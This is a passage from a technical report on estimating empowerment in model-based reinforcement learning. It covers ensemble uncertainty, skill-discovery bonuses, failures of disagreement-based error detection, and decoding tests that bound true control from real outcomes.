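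To get this result, the agent needs closed-loop actions and must also predict how its own beliefs will change. If it chained its averaged one-step model instead, as in the example of the robot on a line, it would learn nothing from the first light and the figure would stay at zero. Reinforcement-learning researchers model these belief changes with a Bayes-adaptive decision process. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) describes this process. Its states combine the state of the environment with the agent's beliefs about the dynamics, and each transition updates both. In the button room, the agent starts in a combined state worth 0 bits for the next press, and any first press takes it to one worth 1 bit.

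This is the smallest case of what Salge and colleagues suggested in 2013, that maximising computed empowerment could lead an agent to explore and learn if it modelled how exploration would affect its own model. In this room, where the agent has to learn the dynamics as it acts, feedback accounts for all of its computed empowerment, which is an exception to their expectation that feedback would seldom matter much.

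The proposal works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. An agent three steps away from the button room must look five steps ahead, since it needs one press to learn the wiring and another to use it. Enlarging the state to include beliefs also greatly increases the computation needed for planning.

The unknown place must also have a chance of offering more empowerment than the agent's current one. Suppose the agent has 1 bit in a familiar room, and the room next door is equally likely to offer 2 bits or nothing. If the agent can look and come back, it will end up with 2 bits half the time and 1 bit otherwise, an average of 1.5, so it should look. If the door locks behind it, the average is 1 bit, the same as staying. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid, the start already offers the maximum one-step empowerment, so even an agent that anticipated its own learning perfectly would have no reason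 to leave.

### Rewards for learning about control

In *Exploration via Empowerment Gain*, Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues (2021) get around this limit by rewarding the agent for improving its learned estimator of its own empowerment. Unexplored states then attract the agent, even when it estimates low empowerment there, because its estimates for those states are inaccurate. Improving an estimate can mean lowering it, as when the agent discovers that a corridor is a dead end.

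In theory, the criterion combines novelty, surprise and learning progress in a single formula. In simple grid worlds, the agent still tried to explore the whole space, but it concentrated on places where it seemed to have more influence and avoided very random areas and traps. Mantiuk and colleagues later got similar behavior by adding information gain to empowerment. According to Garg and colleagues, the method is limited in practice because it needs a finite set of actions and its computation grows exponentially with the horizon.

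Skill discovery has the same problem with unexplored states, although it needs no forward model. The agent picks a skill at random and gets more reward when a discriminator, a classifier like SEE's, can identify that skill from the states the agent reaches. With eight equally likely skills, the reward can reach 3 bits in a familiar state. In a new state it is zero, because the discriminator has no data there and can only guess. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) describes how this can stall training from the start. At first the agent behaves much the same whichever skill it picks, so the discriminator can't tell the skills apart, and the agent gets no reward that would lead it to make them more different.

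*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) introduced a bonus called DISDAIN to counter this pessimism. It trains an ensemble of $N$ discriminators and rewards the agent for reaching states where they disagree:

$$H\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N q_i(Z\mid s)\right)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H\big(q_i(Z\mid s)\big)$$

Here $q_i(Z\mid s)$ is discriminator $i$'s distribution over skills in state $s$. Suppose there are two skills and two discriminators. If one discriminator gives the first skill a 100% chance and the other gives the second skill a 100% chance, their average is an even split, and the bonus is 1 bit. If both give each skill a 50% chance, the bonus is zero. Both then predict that the state doesn't reveal the skill, so more visits would probably not help.

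The bonus has the same form as the earlier expression for what averaging removes from mutual information, $I(A;\Theta\mid S')$, with skills in place of actions and discriminators in place of candidate models. It therefore adds back roughly the amount that the agent's uncertainty had removed. Across a range of tasks, agents trained with the bonus learned more distinct skills.

*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out, however, that the bonus for a new region runs out soon after the first skills reach it, because the discriminators come to agree there. Skills that arrive later get little or no bonus, and most skills may stay in easily reached states. The agent also gets no bonus for visiting a new state if all the discriminators make the same mistake about it.

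### Whether a better causal model means more empowerment

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that if agents learn an accurate causal model of the world, "they will necessarily increase their empowerment", and that increasing empowerment leads in turn to a more accurate model. Their reasoning is conceptual. They adopt a view of causation in which changing a cause reliably changes its effect, and empowerment measures the same kind of relation between actions and outcomes.

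Whether the first half of the claim is true depends on which kind of empowerment it refers to, true or computed. Learning about a room doesn't change the agent's true empowerment there, but it can raise or lower the computed value. Computed empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit when an agent learns how the two buttons work, and falls from 0.96 bits to 0 when the agent in the enclosed cell learns that it can't move.

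A weaker version of the claim holds. A Bayesian agent can't expect an observation to lower its computed empowerment for a given state. This is because capacity is convex, and the agent's averaged model of the state before the observation is the average of the models it might have afterwards, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. In the earlier case with one known action and ten possible results for the other, trying the second action raises computed empowerment from 0.76 bits to 0.9 on average, although one time in ten it falls to zero.

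Yiu and colleagues may mean something closer to usable control, since they write that knowledge is power. An agent that learns the wiring of the two buttons can turn on a chosen light every time instead of half the time. Accurate knowledge can't reduce this ability, because the agent could always act as it would have without the knowledge. But some accurate knowledge doesn't increase the ability either, such as learning that a lever does nothing.

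Their experiment tests the related question of whether people notice and prefer causal relations that give them control over varied outcomes. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that made stars. One always made the same size of star, one made random sizes, and one made a large, medium or small star depending on the slot used. The third machine has an empowerment of 1.58 bits and the others have none. Asked to make an extra-small star, 81% of adults and 46% of children chose the right slot on the third machine, compared with 33% expected by chance. Asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the third. The results suggest that people use something like empowerment to judge causal relations, but the experiment didn't vary the accuracy of participants' causal models, so it doesn't test the claim that accuracy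 raises empowerment.

Mantiuk and colleagues' results are evidence against the second half of the claim. Their tabular agent pursued empowerment and learned almost nothing about the grid beyond its starting point. *Towards empowerment gain through causal structure learning in model-based reinforcement learning* also proposes that causal knowledge and empowerment reinforce each other, but its method first trains a causal model of the dynamics and only then uses empowerment to guide exploration and refine that model.

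## Correcting the estimate and testing it on real transitions

An agent can adjust a bad empowerment estimate before exploration exposes it. If the agent keeps its candidate models separate instead of averaging them straight away, it can measure how much of a prediction's spread comes from ignorance and adjust the estimate accordingly. But this only helps if the candidates disagree where they are wrong, so the agent also needs a test that doesn't depend on its models.

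### Separating ignorance from noise

The usual way to get several candidate models with neural networks is to train an ensemble. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state, and the variance represents transition noise. Differences between the networks' predictions reflect epistemic uncertainty, and they tend to be small where data are plentiful and larger elsewhere.

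For $K$ equally weighted members with means $\mu_k$ and variances $\sigma_k^2$, the variance of the combined prediction splits exactly into these two parts:

$$\frac1K\sum_k \sigma_k^2 \;+\; \frac1K\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. Suppose that in one state both members of a two-member ensemble predict a next position of 0 with variance 1. In another state, one member predicts −1 and the other +1, each with almost no variance. The total variance is about 1 in both states, but it is all noise in the first and almost all disagreement in the second. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* uses this split, but an empowerment calculation that received only the paper's merged Gaussian would again treat the disagreement as noise.

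The same split works for entropy, which also covers discrete outcomes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard form. In this report's notation, it is

$$H(\bar p(S'\mid s,a)) = \frac1K\sum_k H(p_k(S'\mid s,a)) + I(\Theta;S'\mid s,a)$$

The last term is the disagreement in bits. It is zero when all members make the same prediction, even a vague one. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of split to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights. It uses the split to choose policies by a criterion that weighs expected cost, model error and noise separately.

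Over several steps, the agent also has to decide when to switch between members. Chua and colleagues tried drawing a new member at every step and keeping one member for a whole rollout. They point out that keeping one member allows the two kinds of uncertainty to be separated. It also avoids the chaining error in the earlier example of the robot on a line.

Disagreement is an imperfect measure of ignorance even for a single step. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) divides disagreement into variation from the data sample and variation from randomness in training. It also cautions that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated.

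### Four estimates from the same candidates

Once the agent has separate candidates, there are several ways to turn them into one empowerment estimate:

- The capacity of the averaged model.
- The average of the candidates' capacities.
- The lowest capacity of any candidate. This is at least as high as the compound capacity, because each candidate can use its own best action distribution.
- The average of the capacities minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is a weight $\lambda$ times $I(\Theta;S'\mid A)$, the disagreement averaged over equally likely actions.

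The penalty comes from reinforcement learning. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes MOPO, a method that subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty from the reward for each imagined transition.

The table compares the four estimates, in bits, for a two-member ensemble and an agent with two actions, A and B. The penalty weight is 1.

| What the members predict | Averaged model | Average capacity | Lowest capacity | Average minus penalty |
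|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both members: A opens the left door, B the right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both members: either action opens the left or right door at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 1: A left, B right. Member 2: A right, B left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 1: A left, B right. Member 2: A front, B back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both members: A left. Member 1: B left. Member 2: B right | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

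In the room with two untried buttons, the two members disagree only about which button does what. Each predicts full control, so averaging their capacities restores the missing bit.

But suppose A and B are levers that open nothing, and both networks have extrapolated wrongly, in opposite directions. Their predictions could be identical to those for the buttons, where one network is right, and the average capacity would then overstate the agent's control by 1 bit. No formula that uses only the networks' predictions can distinguish the two rooms.

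The averaged model gives the correct zero for these levers, but only because the predicted effects happen to overlap. If the members predict four different doors, the averaged model also gives 1 bit. The lowest capacity does not help in either case. Like the compound capacity, it is safe only if the true dynamics are among the candidates, and a few neural networks trained on similar data may all be wrong.

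The penalised score gives zero for the dead levers in both cases, but it also gives zero for the real buttons. With a weight of 1 and a given action distribution, it follows from the gap identity that the penalised score is

$$I(A;S') - I(\Theta;S')$$

This is the averaged model's mutual information minus the information that the outcome alone would give about which member is right, so it never exceeds the averaged model's mutual information. A smaller weight is less cautious. The untried buttons score $1-\lambda$ bits, so an agent that could instead go to a familiar room that scores 0.53 bits would choose the buttons only if the weight were below 0.47. The theory doesn't determine the right weight. Applying the penalty to the averaged model's capacity would count the agent's ignorance twice and give the buttons −1 bit.

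Averaging capacities also worsens the bias from scarce data if the members come from resampling, because resampling adds more chance variation. In the earlier room with random doors, resampling raises the false control after ten presses of each button from 0.04 to 0.08 bits.

### Exploring and relying on control

The average capacity suits exploration because it is the capacity a Bayesian agent expects to compute once it has learned the dynamics. If two levers turn out to be dead and the agent can leave again, it wastes only a few presses. The average capacity is also unaffected by uncertainty unrelated to control. Suppose the members agree that both buttons open the same door but disagree about which door. Plan2Explore, another method described in *World Models*, would send the agent there because it rewards reaching states where the ensemble disagrees. The average capacity there is zero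 because the agent will have no control whichever member is right.

Options that exist only in the model are more dangerous when an agent is about to rely on its control, for example by entering a corridor it can't back out of. The penalised score or the lowest capacity is safer in this case. However, the lowest capacity depends on the size of the ensemble, since a single member that predicts no control makes it zero.

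The same ensemble can guide exploration and make the trained controller cautious. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) tested this with autonomous vehicles and wheeled robots in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*. Their controller is rewarded for disagreement during exploration and penalised for total uncertainty, including noise, after training. An empowerment maximiser should be penalised only for disagreement, because capacity already falls as noise increases. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter rule that confines model rollouts to states and actions where the remaining uncertainty is below a threshold.

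Caution is sometimes unnecessary, even when the agent can't collect more data during training. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a distribution of possible world models without penalising uncertainty. The agent's actions depend on its history, so it can adapt to whichever model fits. It was competitive with leading cautious methods and set new records on seven datasets. This resembles the closed-loop calculation for the two lights, where an agent that will see the first result doesn't need to lower its estimate of its control. However, Ni and colleagues tested the agent on task rewards, not empowerment.

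Few of these corrections have been applied to empowerment:

| Estimate or correction | Best suited to | Tested for empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged model | A single try | Yes, by Jung and colleagues and Mantiuk and colleagues |
| Average capacity | Exploration | Apparently not |
| Lowest capacity | Relying on control | Apparently not |
| Disagreement penalty | Relying on control | Apparently not; adapted from model-based reinforcement learning |
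| Information gain combined with empowerment | Exploration | Yes, by Mantiuk and colleagues |
| Bonus for disagreement between decoders | Exploration | Yes, for a related skill-discovery objective |

Mantiuk and colleagues tried adding and multiplying the two rewards. They chose information gain over novelty partly because it is meant to improve the dynamics model, which the agent needs to compute empowerment. The decoder bonus is DISDAIN, from *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*. It improved skill learning more than general-purpose exploration bonuses did, in a small grid world and across 57 Atari games. But it corrects for uncertainty in the decoder, not in a forward model.

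### When disagreement misses the error

All the ensemble corrections assume that members disagree more where the model is less accurate. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for the type of model that Dreamer uses to predict its latent state, a compressed description of the world.

Berger and colleagues trained two versions of the model on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained each version five times on each task, for a million steps per run. They measured uncertainty by how much a separate ensemble of five networks disagreed about the next latent state. For each run, they picked ten starting states with low disagreement and ten with high disagreement, and used the model to generate ten 50-step rollouts from each. They then executed the same actions in the simulator and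 measured how far the predicted body positions were from the simulator's.

The error grew over the imagined rollouts from both sets of starting states, but disagreement did not grow with it. From familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout. From unfamiliar states, it started high but quickly fell to the same low level. The model also systematically overestimated the rewards in its imagined rollouts, though its reward predictions were accurate when it received a new observation at each step.

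Berger and colleagues suggest that the model has an attractor, meaning that imagined rollouts drift towards states that were common in training, whether or not the real system would go there. The ensemble members make similar predictions in those states, so the estimated uncertainty is low just when the rollout no longer matches the real system. The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. It comes from two-dimensional plots of rollouts from the best run on each task, and Berger and colleagues describe it as qualitative.

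They didn't compute empowerment, but the same drift could distort it in either direction. If different action sequences all drift to the same familiar state, the model will understate control. If an imagined robot that has fallen over drifts back to normal walking, the model will overstate control by counting options the robot has lost. A penalty based on disagreement at the end of the rollout would miss both errors. Summing disagreement over the whole rollout would at least include the earlier disagreement that signals a problem.

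*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reports a different failure in DINO-WM, a model that predicts features from a fixed image encoder. In the simulated task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block. When the floor became slippery partway through, the error in the block's predicted position rose by a factor of 2.79, while disagreement between three predictors fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

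The cause seems to be that none of the predictors uses the block's motion. Each predictor received three frames, but removing the block's motion from them hardly changed its accuracy. A slippery floor is visible only in how the block moves, so none of the predictors could detect it. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't expect a more varied ensemble to help. Their three predictors had only about 5% of the original model's training steps, so the absolute levels of disagreement are uncertain, but the fully trained model didn't use the block's motion either.

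They didn't reproduce the attractor. Disagreement kept growing over 50 imagined steps, but it became less useful for identifying wrong predictions. Its rank correlation with the physical error fell from 0.56 at one step to 0.22 at 15 steps.

The slippery floor did affect one signal, roughly doubling the difference between the predicted frame and the actual one. This suggests checking the model against real outcomes, but prediction error alone isn't enough to judge an empowerment estimate, since a model can be wrong about what every button does and still compute the right capacity.

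### Decoding actions from real outcomes

A more direct test is to check whether an observer can tell from real outcomes what the agent did:

1. Choose a state and a probability distribution over action sequences. A good choice is the distribution that achieves the capacity of the forward model.
2. Put the agent in that state, draw a sequence at random from the distribution, execute it in the real environment and record the outcome. Repeat this many times.
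3. Use some of the trials to train a decoder that assigns a probability to each sequence given the outcome.
4. On the remaining trials, take the log of the decoder's probability for the sequence that the agent actually used, minus the log of the probability of drawing that sequence. Average the results.
5. Compare this average with the computed empowerment.

The average in step 4 is the variational bound from earlier, computed from real outcomes instead of imagined ones. Apart from sampling error, it can't exceed true empowerment. In state 3 of the three-state world, the model with an imaginary exit computes 1 bit. But in the real environment every trial ends in state 3, so the decoder can only guess the action, and a sensible decoder scores zero. For the two untried buttons, the averaged model computes zero, but the test gives 1 bit.

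The test is more conclusive about underestimates than overestimates. If the score is clearly above the computed value, the model understates control. If it is below, the model may overstate control, or the decoder may be poor. Suppose two buttons give perfect control, so true empowerment is 1 bit, but the decoder identifies the right button only 90% of the time. If it assigns a probability of 90% to its guesses, the score is 0.53 bits. If it overconfidently assigns 99%, the score drops to 0.32 bits. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to get upper bounds as well, but these require the probability of each outcome given the input, which the agent doesn't know.

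One way to check the decoder is to train a copy on the same number of outcomes from the forward model. If the copy gets close to the computed value on the model's outcomes but the original falls well short on real ones, the forward model is more likely than the decoder to be causing the shortfall.

The test and the calculation must also use the same definition of an outcome. If the computed value assumes sensor noise, the researcher has to add the same level of noise to the recorded outcomes. Otherwise the decoder could use tiny differences between outcomes in a deterministic simulator to tell action sequences apart. For closed-loop empowerment, the agent has to draw whole policies instead of fixed action sequences.

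The estimate also depends on the distribution from which the agent draws its action sequences. In state 2 of the three-state world, for example, the capacity is 1 bit, but even a perfect decoder gives an estimate of only about 0.2 bits if the agent draws all five-step sequences equally often. Using the forward model's best distribution avoids this if the model is roughly right, but another distribution might reveal more control if the model is badly wrong.

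The agent also has to return to the same state for every trial, which isn't always practical. In state 2, taking action D moves it to state 3 for good, so it can't run another trial unless someone resets the environment. A simulator can usually restore a state exactly, but a physical robot can only return to a similar one, and differences between starting positions can make the outcomes harder to decode. The test also can't cover states that the agent can't reach or would damage by acting there, and these may be the states where an accurate estimate matters most.

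Of the states that can be tested, the most useful to test are those the agent prefers, because maximising the estimate selects for overestimates. Fresh trials in a state the agent has already chosen avoid this bias, which is known as the optimizer's curse. If the agent tests 100 states and picks the one with the highest score, the bias returns.

The test could also help interpret claims about learning. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes "objective" empowerment, computed from the true dynamics, from "subjective" empowerment, computed from the agent's beliefs. It uses the subjective version to show that empowerment increases as an agent explores. Decoding real outcomes at the same states would show whether the agent had as much control as the subjective estimate implied.

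### How much control a sample can prove

Proving a small amount of control takes few trials. Suppose the agent presses two buttons equally often and the decoder guesses every held-out press correctly. The table gives the amount of true empowerment this establishes with 99% confidence.

| Correct guesses, with no errors | Proven empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |

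Large amounts can be much harder to prove. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes $N$ samples of two variables and outputs a lower bound on their mutual information. They require the bound to be "distribution-free", which means that it must hold with at least 99% probability whatever the true distribution is. For 50 or more samples, they prove that the output will, with at least 96% probability, be no higher than

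$$2\ln N + 5$$

nats. A guaranteed bound can therefore grow only as the logarithm of the number of samples. A thousand samples can't reliably certify more than about 27 bits, and a million can't certify more than about 47. Certifying 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples.

The proof relies on worlds that look the same in a small sample. Suppose an agent runs $N$ trials and gets a different outcome each time. The number of possible outcomes might be practically unlimited or only a few dozen times $N^2$. Even in the second case, outcomes would rarely repeat in $N$ trials, so the agent can't tell the two worlds apart from its data. A bound that holds in every world must hold in the one with fewer outcomes, where mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

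Brekelmans and colleagues note that this limit arises when neither variable's distribution is known. It doesn't apply to the decoding test, because the tester knows the distribution of the actions and therefore their exact entropy. The only unknown is how uncertain the action remains once the outcome is known. The decoder's average log loss gives an upper bound on that uncertainty, and McAllester and Stratos show that upper bounds of this kind avoid the limit.

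Suppose an agent randomly sets each of 1,000 switches on or off. If a decoder reads all 1,000 commands correctly in each of 100 held-out trials, this proves at least 950 bits of empowerment with 99% confidence. If the probability of each action were unknown, the same trials could certify only about 20 bits. The limit therefore matters most for recorded behaviour, where those probabilities may be unavailable.

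Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, cite the limit as a reason not to estimate mutual information from samples. Their method, which is similar to Latent-GCE, avoids the sampling problem, but it computes the capacity of the learned model, and the real environment may offer less control. To check their estimates, they compared their empowerment map for a pendulum with one computed from the known dynamics and found the two qualitatively similar. A decoding test at a few points on the map would have given a lower bound on the pendulum's actual empowerment there.
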